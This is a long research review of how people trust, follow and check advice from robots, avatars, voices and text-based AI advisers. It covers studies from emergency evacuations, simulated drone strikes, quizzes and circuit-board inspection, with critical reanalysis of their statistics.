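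The robot then made four odd requests: to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password the robot supplied. People rated the faulty robot significantly less trustworthy but did not differ detectably in how willingly they obeyed it. With 40 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in obedience, but the drop in trust did not lead to general refusal.

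*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, a follow-up paper by the same group, sorts the reasons people gave for what they did. Twenty-six of the 40 described following instructions without questioning them, which the researchers called autopilot. Eight mentioned being in an experiment, and six expressed regret. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, in which case its clumsy driving was no reason to doubt the researcher. "Autopilot" may be too strong a word. Booth and colleagues, summarizing the experiment, report that people were less willing to do things that could not be undone, so participants seem to have considered the consequences of a request even while overlooking the robot's faults.

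Salem and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a body either, because no laptop or loudspeaker made the same requests. But judging by the questionnaire alone, people would have seemed to adjust sensibly to a faulty robot.

The dormitory experiment contains a starker example. Harvard had received several bomb threats in the preceding years, and some people said in interviews afterwards that they had thought the robot might be a bomb. Of the eight who were alone and had this thought, seven helped the robot anyway. The group is tiny, and briefly considering that a robot might be a bomb is different from believing that it is one. Still, these people had identified a serious risk and could have avoided it by walking on. An overseer who spots a fault needs a further reason to act on it, such as a clear duty to intervene or a rule for when to stop the machine.

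### Explanations from a robot that has just failed

An explanation can persuade people to follow a faulty robot after they have abandoned it. In the virtual office, a speech bubble reading "This exit is closer" led many participants who had seen the robot take a detour to follow it again. The robot's exit was actually about as far away as the marked one, but participants did not check. An apology or a promise to do better also worked during the emergency, but had no significant effect when given straight after the detour.

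Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested several messages in a similar simulation. A robot first led people to a meeting room in a figure of eight around some office cubicles. When the emergency began, a crowd of animated figures ran left while the robot pointed right. Both exits were equally far away. About 60 people received each message.

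| The robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| ...because I am a robot? | 25% |
| ...because I am an emergency robot? | 32% |
| ...because I know the closest exit? | 44% |

"Because I am a robot" is what psychologists call a placebic explanation, one with the form of a reason but no useful content. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people complied more readily with a request that included an empty reason. Here the empty reason did not make people significantly more likely to follow the robot than silence or the bare request did. The last two messages did increase following compared with silence, but the figure for silence came from an earlier experiment, reported in Nayyar and Wagner's *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, so the researchers had not randomly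 assigned people to silence or a message.

The messages made people more willing to follow the robot, but the experiment does not show that they improved people's judgement, because it did not test whether people could tell good directions from bad. The exits were equally far away, so following the robot was neither a better choice nor a worse one. People could not check whether the robot knew the closest exit, and its performance a minute earlier gave them reason to doubt it. Explanations meant to help people predict a robot's behaviour are different because their success depends on whether the predictions come true.

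Nayyar and colleagues warn that empty or incorrect explanations may make people trust robots too much. In their second experiment, with 116 people, a more detailed explanation did not make people more likely to follow the robot. In the long message, the robot said it knew where the emergency was and could use its camera to find the nearest unblocked exit. After hearing this, 39% of people followed it, compared with 42% after the single sentence about the closest exit. The long message also delayed people's exit by about seven seconds.

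## Taking a robot's advice in simulated drone strikes

An overseer usually has an opinion about a case and must decide whether to keep it when the machine's answer differs. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied this decision by having people commit to an answer before they heard a robot's. In the first of two experiments, the robot was in the room with some people and projected on a screen for others.

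### Twelve targets

Participants played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 destinations, some occupied by enemies and others by civilian allies. At each destination, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four had a checkmark, meaning enemies, and four had a tilde, meaning allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

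The robot then gave its own answer, agreeing with the participant on half the trials and disagreeing on the rest, regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant identified the target again, gave a new confidence rating and heard the robot's reaction, then either fired a missile or withdrew. Participants never found out whether any of their decisions were correct.

The robot told participants that it was programmed to process such images, that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. In fact, it could not process images. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice. The task was a hard memory test framed as drone warfare and did not imitate real military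 targeting.

### A robot two metres away

The analysis of Experiment 1 covered 135 students. For 66 of them, the adviser was RoboThespian, a 1.75-metre humanoid robot standing two metres from their table. The other 69 saw an animated version projected at the same height and about the same distance, with identical speech and gestures.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed 58.3% of their identifications. When it agreed, they reversed only 1.2%, so having a second chance does not by itself explain the reversals. On the trials with disagreement, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. UC Merced's news release, *Study*, gives the drop as about 70% to about 50%, but this applies only to those trials. Across all 12 trials, accuracy would have fallen to roughly 63%, because people kept nearly all their answers when the robot agreed.

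Because there were only two possible answers, we can estimate from these figures how often people followed good and bad advice. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, then when it disagreed they gave up a right answer about 53% of the time (their over-reliance rate) and a wrong one about 72% of the time (an under-reliance rate of 28%). That gives a d′ of about 0.5, which means they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, probably because they knew when they were unsure. Their initial confidence averaged 66 for the answers they kept despite disagreement and 49 for those they reversed.

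The robot's agreement may also have done harm. It raised people's confidence by an average of 16 points, even though it was random and therefore no evidence that they were right. More than a quarter of the first answers were wrong, and an overseer who is falsely reassured about a wrong answer has less reason to check it.

People were more willing to change an identification from "enemy" to "ally" than the reverse, which suggests that they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. But after the robot disagreed with them, 61.9% of their final choices to fire or withdraw still sided with the robot against their own first identification.

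The physical robot and the projection did not differ detectably in how much they influenced people's identifications, decisions to fire or confidence. People rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.86) and slightly more alive.

### Looks, speech and a text box

Experiment 2 moved the task online, with 423 adults in the United States, and compared three virtual robots. The first was the humanoid from Experiment 1. The second was a machine with cameras and no face or limbs that spoke the same lines in the same voice. The third looked like the second and explained the task aloud, but then gave its answers in a text box and did not react to people's choices.

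| Virtual robot | Response during the task | Identifications reversed after disagreement | Average intelligence rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Speech, gestures and facial expressions | 67.9% | 4.00 |
| Machine with cameras | The same speech | 68.9% | 4.17 |
| Machine with cameras | Text box | 65.1% | 3.97 |

Giving the machine responsive speech instead of a text box increased reversals by 3.8 percentage points, but replacing it with a humanoid that spoke the same way did not increase them. If human-likeness had any effect, it therefore came from how the robot talked, not how it looked. The speaking robots also put more pressure on people, by saying things like "I still think these are allies" or thanking them for changing their minds. The experiment cannot separate the effect of these reactions from the effect of hearing a voice.

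Even the effect of speech is uncertain. Holbrook and colleagues report that human-likeness had a modest but statistically significant influence on identifications, but their model also includes the trials on which the robot agreed. The difference is less convincing for the disagreement trials alone. Each group made a little over 800 decisions after a disagreement, and a gap of 3.8 points could easily arise by chance in samples of that size, even if every decision came from a different person. Each person actually made about six of these decisions, which weakens the evidence further.

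Other experiments on humanlike speech give conflicting results. In a general-knowledge quiz run by Schreuter and others, people conformed more often to an assistant with a human voice than to one that used text. But Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people liked humanlike agents better but were generally less influenced by them. Scott-Sharoni attributes the weaker influence to people's belief that machines are more objective than humans. If so, a robot that sounds more human could lose some of the authority it has as a machine.

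The clearest result of experiment 2 is that people often deferred to all three robots. They reversed about two-thirds of their identifications after a robot disagreed, even when the robot was a box that displayed text. Holbrook and colleagues report that accuracy on these trials fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, but the second figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. People reversed 67.3% of their answers overall and were more likely to reverse wrong ones, so if they started at 65% on these trials too, their final accuracy should have been about 45% or higher.

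### Could a modest effect of presence have gone unnoticed?

Holbrook and colleagues expected the physical robot to have more influence. They suggest that the human-like looks and behavior of both versions in experiment 1 may have hidden any effect of physical presence. Experiment 2 does not test this explanation, because none of its robots were physically present, but it does give some reason to doubt it. If a text box can produce nearly as many reversals as a humanoid, the effect of human-likeness seems too weak to hide much. A better test would put the plain machine in the room for some people and on a screen for others.

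The body may also have mattered little because the robot's gestures gave no clue to which symbol had appeared, and because its advice was not strange, unlike the request to throw books in the trash. The projection was life-sized and in the same room, so it may have felt more present than a robot on a small television.

The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Converted into percentages, the published model's best estimate is about 5 percentage points more reversals with the physical robot, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 7 points fewer to 17 points more. This assumes that the model's embodiment figure describes the disagreement trials, which is the only reading that fits its other numbers. A very large effect of presence is therefore unlikely, but the data are compatible with a 10-point increase, which would matter to anyone overseeing a faulty machine.

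Physical presence could have a small effect by making the robot seem more intelligent. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed more of their answers when it disagreed. In experiment 1, people rated the physical robot about a third of a standard deviation higher in intelligence. If seeing the robot as more intelligent caused the extra reversals, that difference would have raised the reversal rate by about 4 or 5 points, close to the best estimate of the effect of presence.

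However, people rated the robot's intelligence only after the task, so some may have called it intelligent because they had already followed its advice. Holbrook and colleagues take the link between the ratings and following the robot as a sign that people changed their answers partly because they believed it was competent, not merely to conform. This is plausible, but they would have had to vary the robot's apparent intelligence to establish it.

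### Was it a mistake to trust the robot?

The robot's advice in experiment 1 was random, so participants should have ignored it and kept their 72% accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows an AI when it disagrees with them, and compares it with that of a rational person who knows how accurate they and the AI are. A rational person would almost never follow a random adviser, so participants relied on the robot far too heavily when they followed it in 58.3% of disagreements.

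Participants did not know that the advice was random. Guo and colleagues point out that people can follow an AI wrongly because they misjudge its accuracy, or because they judge it correctly but don't act on that judgement. Here, participants seem to have misjudged the robot's accuracy. In experiment 2, they rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Someone who believes the adviser is better should switch, and those who rated the robot furthest above themselves were the most likely to do so.

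Participants had some reason to believe this. Remembering which of eight pictures had a checkmark is hard for a person but easy for a computer with a working camera. The robot also agreed with everyone on the practice trial. But it had said it could make mistakes, and it then disagreed with people half the time. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have inferred from this that it was faulty.

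The disagreements were weaker evidence about the robot's accuracy than they may seem. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time, the robot is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 32% of trials, or roughly four out of 12. Participants experienced six disagreements, but a robot this accurate would produce six or more in about 16% of 12-trial sessions. The disagreements were even weaker evidence for people who thought they were guessing, because someone who is right only half the time should expect six disagreements whether the robot is perfect or useless.

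Disagreements are more informative when people are sure of their own answers. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) studied people predicting whether speed daters wanted to meet again, with help from a machine-learning model. When people had no information about the model's accuracy, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them on cases where most people felt confident. The drone participants could have judged the robot the same way, but their initial confidence averaged only 55 out of 100, so they had few sure answers to compare with the robot's. Judging a model this way also misleads people who are confidently wrong, because they rely more on a model that shares their mistakes.

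Whether people "overtrusted" the robot therefore depends on the definition. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, an earlier paper by Holbrook and colleagues, defines overtrust as underestimating the chance that a robot's recommendation is faulty, the potential harm from following it, or both. The participants probably did underestimate the chance of a fault, which counts as overtrust under this definition. But many had a defensible reason to switch, given what they knew. The experiments show that people readily assume an untested machine is competent, which is a different failing from ignoring good evidence that it isn't.

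Neither experiment included a human adviser, so they do not show whether people would have deferred less to a stranger who claimed to have seen the symbol. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human advisers, using 62 military cadets who had worked with one or the other for three months. The cadets decided how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in a hypothetical war, then received written advice from their assistant. After the advice, 49% of those with the robot changed their answer, compared with 48% of those with the human. The groups were so small that the true difference could exceed 20 percentage points in either direction, and the dilemma had no correct answer. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that whenever people reverse a decision on a robot's advice, they do so because the adviser is a machine.

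### When people can check the advice

People follow bad advice less often when they can compare it with evidence in front of them. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked people to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. As in the drone task, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. But on the easier trials, they could check the aircraft against a guide.

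After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that wrong advice from an AI led young members of the public to switch to the wrong answer on about 18% of these trials, and West Point cadets on about 8%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 53% in the drone task, because they include trials on which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI and so could not switch to it. The adviser was also only a written description of an algorithm, so the experiment did not test the effect of a body.

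A humanlike body may even make people trust a robot less once they can see its errors. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that people became more suspicious of a humanoid that made errors, especially if it was an expressive conversation partner. Participants in the drone simulations never saw an error they could recognize, so their robot could not lose trust in this way.

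Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. Their participants chose an answer and rated their confidence before the robot spoke, but this simple form of the first remedy did not prevent the reversals. Information about the adviser's accuracy may help more. When Lu and Yin told people how accurate the model had been on earlier cases, they decided how much to rely on it mostly from that figure, and no longer from how often it had agreed with them.

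## Telling good advice from bad through avatars, voices and text

Participants in the strike simulation had a single adviser, which they could only follow or ignore. Overseers often have several sources and have to learn which ones deserve attention. *A Comparison of Avatar-, Video-, and Robot-Mediated Interaction on Users’ Trust* (2016), an experiment at University College London, tested whether an adviser's form makes this harder. Twenty-four students and staff answered 30 general-knowledge questions, winning chocolates for right answers. The questions were hard enough that people in a pretest got only 31% right when choosing from four options. For each question, participants could ask one of two advisers. One was right 93% of the time and the other 36%, but participants did not know which was which.

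### Two advisers, one usually wrong

Each adviser appeared on a different medium: a life-size video, an avatar projected at the same size, or a RoboThespian, the same make of humanoid robot that Holbrook and colleagues later used. Both advisers were recordings of one actress, made before and after training, and every medium used the same soundtrack. The researchers told participants that the avatar and the robot represented someone, were not autonomous and would not react to them. The experiment therefore compared ways of presenting a human adviser, and its results apply to AI agents only by analogy.

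Participants rarely knew the answers, so they had to judge the advisers by how they came across. The trained actress smiled more and looked more confident, and the untrained one made less eye contact. Participants might choose the expert more often because they can tell who the expert is, or because they prefer the expert's medium. To separate these effects, the researchers swapped which medium presented the expert for half the participants in each pairing. Suppose people favour the expert by an amount s and the robot over the avatar by an amount m. They will ask the expert 0.5 + s + m of the time when the robot is the expert, and 0.5 + s − m of the time when the avatar is. The average of the two rates is 0.5 + s, and half their difference is m.

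| Pairing | Expert on the first medium | Expert on the second medium | Did swapping the roles matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and avatar | People favoured the expert | No clear preference | Yes (p = 0.025) |
| Video and avatar | People favoured the expert | No clear preference | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Robot and video | People favoured the expert | People favoured the expert | No (p = 0.983) |

Overall, 61.5% of requests went to the expert, and the share grew as the quiz went on. At that rate, about 71% of the advice people received would be right, compared with 64.5% if they had chosen advisers at random and 93% if they had always asked the expert. People did worse when the expert was an avatar and the non-expert was on video, asking the non-expert slightly more than half the time.

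This could be prejudice against avatars, or the avatar may have hidden the signs of confidence that showed who the expert was. The arithmetic above can't distinguish these explanations, because it assumes that people read both media equally well. Each combination had only four participants, so the lack of a difference between robot and video is weak evidence that they have the same effect. The experiment counted whom people asked, not how often they accepted a wrong answer.

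Participants' comments suggest that seeing more of an adviser made them more confident in their judgment without improving it. One chose the non-expert on video for a final high-stakes question because her facial expressions were easier to see. Another reasoned that a "robot must be intelligent", although the researchers had explained that the robot represented a person. In an earlier study by Riegelsberger and colleagues, from 2006, people sought advice more through audio and video than through an avatar or text with a photograph, so an adviser did not need a visible body to attract questions.

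### Hints from a robot, a tablet or a loudspeaker

Reig, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of Agent Loyalty with Ancillary Users*, tested an agent that mixed good and bad advice. Forty-eight people played spies who had 20 minutes to search an office for the seven letters of a password. The office also held seven decoys, and disturbing enough of them would set off an alarm. An agent, introduced as the office owner's personal assistant, usually gave seven hints. In the helpful version, five led to letters and two to decoys, while in the unhelpful version, two led to letters and five to decoys.

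The agent was either a tablet with animated eyes on a motorized base (the robot), the same tablet on a fixed stand, or a voice from a pair of speakers. A hidden researcher operated all three. The robot's head turned toward each hidden tag as it gave the hint.

The agent's form had no detectable effect on scores from two standard trust questionnaires or, judging by video recordings, on how often people took up its hints. People responded positively to about six hints in the helpful version and five in the unhelpful one, where most hints led to decoys. Following hints in the unhelpful version was partly over-reliance, but looking where a hint pointed was also the obvious way to check it.

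Reig and colleagues concluded that people may prefer a robot or a bodiless voice to a virtual figure, although each participant met only one of the three and so never chose between them. The conclusion rests mainly on how difficult participants found the task, which they rated 5.0 on average with the figure on the fixed tablet and 3.88 with either alternative. The difference across the three groups was statistically significant, but no two groups differed significantly from each other. People also rated the tablet figure as more dangerous than the robot. Reig and colleagues suggest that the figure's changing eyes drew attention without helping anyone find a clue, whereas the robot's head pointed somewhere useful and people could ignore the speakers.

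People agreed more strongly that the voice had made mistakes (5.31 out of 7) than that the robot had (3.44), although the script was the same. People nearly always noticed bad hints in every condition, so the ratings seem to reflect how they explained the hints rather than how well they detected errors. Reig and colleagues suspect that the voice seemed to know less about the room, so its bad hints looked like malfunctions.

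That impression may have made the voice's behaviour harder to interpret. When participants described the agent's goal in their own words, 12 of 16 answers about the robot correctly identified it as helping or hindering, as did 11 of 15 about the tablet figure. Only 4 of 12 answers about the voice were correct, and people misjudged both its helpful and unhelpful versions. A gap this large between the visible agents and the voice would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But the researchers sorted these answers afterwards and did not test the gap, so a larger experiment is needed to confirm it. If the gap is real, a visible figure can help people recognize that an agent is working against them, even when it does not change how much they say they trust the agent.

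### The same language model in different forms

Developers can now put one language model behind a text box, a voice, an avatar or a robot. No published experiment appears to compare all four and count the wrong answers people accept from each. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) reported that research on robots running language models had not yet measured whether people changed their decisions to follow the robot's suggestions. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (November 2026) said researchers still needed to test the effect of adding a visible body to a voice.

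Most existing comparisons collect ratings. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked ten psychology practitioners to pose as distressed first-year students and talk to agents that offered emotional support. Average trust was 7.5 out of 10 for voice-only agents and 7.05 for virtual humans, but the sample was small and the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. One of the two voice agents was ChatGPT's voice mode, and its virtual counterpart ran on another company's product, so they differed in more than whether they had a face. Some practitioners found the face friendly, while others felt less pressure with only a voice, and one said the voice let them imagine someone they trusted.

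*Botson* (2026) compared GPT-4o as a voice with GPT-4o in a small robot. People rated the voice as more helpful (4.33, compared with 2.83), but on average they did not trust either more to give correct answers, which was reasonable because both used the same model. Part of the robot's lower helpfulness score came from its less natural voice.

The same model can be less reliable in speech than in text. In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026), a speech-capable OpenAI model scored several percentage points lower on medical exam questions when they were delivered as audio rather than text, so trusting the spoken version slightly less would have been justified. The medium also affects what people talk about. In *Future You* (2025), text, voice and avatar versions of an AI "future self" had equivalent psychological effects, but text conversations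 focused more on careers, while voice and avatar conversations turned more often to family and the meaning of life. To isolate how form affects error detection, researchers would have to fix both the questions and the answers in advance.

The best evidence that an on-screen body can change behaviour comes from an experiment on shopping. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, one of four talking avatars or no conversation. The chatbot and the avatars had the same facts about packaging. Participants made four imaginary purchases before and after at least five minutes of conversation, each time choosing between a product with less packaging and a conventional one. The text chatbot changed their choices no more than no conversation did. An ordinary-looking human avatar led to about 0.4 more low-packaging choices out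 of four than the chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.7).

The avatar added a face, a voice and spoken replies together, so any of them could explain the difference. It did not make people more willing to donate to a climate cause or share climate information. The agents that people rated as most credible also did not have the largest effect on their choices. The main limitation for oversight is that no agent gave wrong advice. The avatars made people more likely to follow a recommendation, but the experiment can't show whether people would have followed a bad one as readily.

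*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) did include wrong advice. Participants predicted people's income, whether they would reoffend, or whether they wanted a second date, using written advice from AIs that were each right 70% of the time. Presenting a panel of three AIs as more human-like made it seem more useful in some tasks, but on average did not change people's accuracy or make them conform more. Agreement among the AIs had a much larger effect. In the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it 60% of the time when two of the three AIs disagreed with them, but only 21% of the time when all three did.

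### How text earns trust it may not deserve

The text box in the strike simulation persuaded people nearly as often as the humanoid did. Gulati and Oliver suggest that plain text can persuade because readers, who often cannot check a chatbot's reasoning, judge it by qualities they can see, such as correct grammar, relevance and a smooth reply. A human adviser with these qualities may also have real knowledge, but a language model can produce them whether its answer is right or wrong, so they are poor evidence of accuracy. Because of the halo effect, in which one good quality influences how people judge others, a good impression of the writing then carries over to the content.

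Gulati and Oliver contrast this with factory automation, where operators get formal training and watch the machine perform over time. They also suggest that many companies have been reluctant to give chatbots faces because people are more at ease with a faceless chatbot. That is speculative, since companies may also be avoiding the cost of building and running an avatar.

Wording affects trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people type questions to a chatbot whose style changed during the session. Among the half of participants who saw competence and warmth vary, trust was 2.3 points higher on a seven-point scale for the most competent version than for the least competent, and 0.6 points higher for the warmest than for the coldest. But the chatbot's instructions covered the content of its replies as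 well as their tone, so some of the extra trust in the competent version may have come from better answers.

People's responses to wrong answers test the fluency argument better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw only a model's written answer, without an explanation or sources, agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. This gives a d′ of about −0.3, which is worse than chance. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, and they caution that the result probably reflects those questions. The study still shows that people can accept most of an agent's errors even when it has no body.

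*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared several ways of explaining an AI's advice. People who could discuss the advice with a language-model agent in text abandoned their own right answers more often than people who got no explanation or a dashboard of explanations, though their overall accuracy was no different. This supports Gulati and Oliver more directly, because fluent conversation weakened people's resistance to bad advice more than a dashboard did.

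Text also has an advantage for catching errors because it stays on the screen. In *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026), people in virtual reality used an assistant that explained how apps handle their data, either in a text chat or through a speaking avatar. The avatar engaged some people but made others uncomfortable. Many preferred text for the complicated parts because they could reread it at their own pace.

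### Eerie figures

An avatar or robot that looks almost human can lower trust by making people uneasy. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* found 41 studies that tested this link. Seventeen reported a direct effect, 24 reported one that was indirect or depended on circumstances, and 10 reported none, with some studies counted twice. According to the review, perhaps the strongest evidence of a direct effect is a 2016 experiment by Mathur and Reichling. Participants saw pictures of robot faces and decided how much of a virtual $100 to entrust to each robot. They entrusted less to robots with nearly human faces that other people found unlikeable.

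Other studies limit how far this applies. In one, people aged 60 and over showed no dip in trust for nearly human robot faces, although younger people did. In another, the dip was smaller when the robot was presented as a tutor than as a hotel clerk. A third found that a hyper-realistic avatar was eerier than a cartoonish one but no less trustworthy. Most of this evidence comes from people rating pictures and videos. Only seven of the review's 53 studies measured behaviour, and none used it to measure trust during live interaction with an agent. The unease might fade after an overseer has worked with the same machine for a week.

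### Does lower trust catch more errors?

One participant in the London quiz distrusted the avatar because it "didn't seem real", although the avatar was the expert in that session. An eerie or artificial face doesn't indicate whether a particular answer is right, so it should make people distrust good and bad advice alike. In the quiz, a dislike of avatars would have helped people when the avatar was the poor adviser and hurt them when it was the good one.

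Low trust ratings don't always lead people to rely on an agent less. The eeriness review describes a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in a more human-like agent, but how much they followed its advice depended mainly on the advice's quality. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes another experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but their accuracy and their reliance on the advice did not change.

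When people rely on an agent less, they catch more errors but also reject more good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures this trade-off, although it varied the detail in an on-screen display, not an agent's body. The AI was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only its overall advice, while others also saw a breakdown of the advice and explanations.

| | Overall advice only | Breakdown and explanations |
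|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Appropriate decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Bias, c | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The fuller display mostly made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, which helped because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right only half the time, people behaving the same way would have made appropriate decisions 56% of the time with either display.

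People followed advice from the plainer display less often, and for every 100 pieces of advice they caught about two more errors but rejected about seven more correct answers. An off-putting avatar that reduced reliance by the same amount would therefore be worthwhile only if accepting an error were at least three and a half times as harmful as rejecting a correct answer.

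## Checking a robot's work for missed errors

In the advice experiments, people were given an answer to accept or reject, but an overseer in a factory often has to find what a machine has overlooked. A robot that misses a crack raises no alarm, so the overseer doesn't know where to look. Someone who has watched the robot do well for an hour may also become complacent.

People make less effort on shared work, such as pulling on a rope, than when they do it alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it is more likely when a partner performs well and nobody can tell who contributed what. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether it also happens when the partner is a robot.

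### Five unmarked defects

Forty-two students inspected pictures of 320 circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. Twenty-two people worked alone, and 20 checked the boards after Panda, an industrial robot arm. Everyone first watched Panda hold a webcam over trays of circuit boards, pausing above each one as if to photograph it. The people who checked after Panda then saw red marks wherever it had supposedly found a defect. The researchers asked them to find any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks.

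The researchers had placed the marks themselves, without any inspection by Panda. They marked every defect in the first three blocks but left five unmarked in the last, so the robot appeared to catch 94.8% of defects overall. People checking after the robot found 3.30 of those five defects on average, while people working alone found 4.23.

The evidence for this gap is only moderately strong. The published p-value of 0.029 is consistent with a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages runs from about 0.1 to 1.8 defects. Scores also varied much more among people with the robot, so some probably missed most of the five defects while others missed none.

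Even so, people and the robot together did far better than people alone, who found about 80% of all the defects. The table shows estimates of how many of the 96 defects would be missed under different arrangements, assuming that people leave the robot's correct marks in place.

| Who inspects the boards | Defects missed out of 96 |
|---|---|
| A person alone | About 19 |
| The robot alone | 5 |
| The robot, then a person who checks as participants did | 1.7 |
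| The robot, then a person as alert as those working alone | 0.8 |

The robot therefore made the inspection much better, but people caught fewer of its errors than they could have. If they had stayed as alert as the people working alone, about half as many defects would have got through.

A more accurate machine can even make the combined result worse. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) presents a formal model in which people have less reason to pay attention as an AI improves. In the circuit-board study, for example, if the robot had missed ten defects instead of five, but its mistakes had kept people as alert as those working alone, about 1.5 defects would have got through, slightly fewer than the actual 1.7.

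### Looking without seeing

The simplest explanation would be that people working with the robot searched less of each board. To test this, the researchers blurred the pictures and gave participants a small square to move with the mouse. Only the part inside the square was sharp, so the computer could record how much of each board a person uncovered and how long they spent on it.

The two groups did not differ detectably on either measure. Both uncovered about 90% of the surface and sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to about 11 with practice. They also gave similar ratings of their effort, performance and how responsible they felt. An employer who tracked where these people looked, or asked how hard they were trying, would not have noticed a problem.

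Cymek and colleagues suggest that people with the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered, so they looked at defects without noticing them. They cite earlier research in which most pilots scanned a cockpit display but failed to notice that the aircraft was in the wrong mode. As Onnasch said in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023), it is much harder to tell whether someone is mentally processing what they see than to track where they are looking.

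The mouse records support this explanation but do not prove it. They are averages for whole boards, and the statistical comparison covered only the first three blocks, before the robot missed anything. If the 10% of the surface that people left blurred was as likely to contain a defect as the rest, it would have hidden an average of about 0.5 of the five defects. People with the robot missed an average of 1.7, so they had probably uncovered most of the defects they missed.

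They might also have noticed a faint scratch but assumed the robot would have marked it if it mattered. In signal detection terms, that would be a higher threshold for reporting a defect, not a poorer ability to see one. A count of false marks on sound boards could help distinguish the two explanations, but the published results do not include one.

People can also look at an error and fail to notice it when software has checked the work first. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tracked people's eyes as they searched pictures of chocolate bars for small fractures. Before each picture, people read on the screen whether an AI had found a fault, and in half of the experiment the AI also drew a box around any fault it reported. When this version of the AI missed a fault, people looked at the fault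 in 68% of trials but reported it in only 49%. In at least 19% of these trials, they therefore looked at a fault and passed the chocolate as sound. The fractures were hard to spot and everyone in the experiment worked with the AI, so these figures do not show that the AI caused the lapses.

### The robot's body or its marks?

Panda's physical presence probably doesn't explain the missed defects, because the robot was in the room with both groups. The people working alone saw the same demonstration, and the robot then supposedly worked on other boards. Both groups could hear it but not see it, because it was behind a partition. After about 30 minutes it finished scanning and the researchers switched it off, so it was silent well before most people reached the last block.

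The groups differed mainly in whether people received the robot's results and thought of it as a teammate. But the researchers had also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one on human-robot collaboration and the other on visual inspection, so people who chose the robot study may already have trusted robots more.

The marks could have drawn attention away from unmarked defects. In the chocolate experiment, a box around the wrong bar raised the error rate from 29.3% to 54.1% and reduced the share of trials in which people looked at the real fault from 74.9% to 53.6%. But when the AI missed a fault and drew no box, people did not make significantly more errors than with the version that never drew boxes. The circuit-board task falls between these cases because participants saw four boards at a time, with about one mark among them in the last block. A mark on one board could therefore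 have distracted them from a defect on another.

Software can cause much the same loss without a robot. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which people without medical training searched mammograms for cancers. When software failed to mark a cancer or marked the wrong place, people missed more cancers than when they never had the software. Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Offloading under cognitive load*, found a similar drop in effort when people tracked moving targets on a screen. People chose to track 3.4 targets on average when working alone but only 2.4 when a computer partner shared the task. Dividing the work was sensible because it improved their accuracy, but it also shows that people hand over work to a partner with no body.

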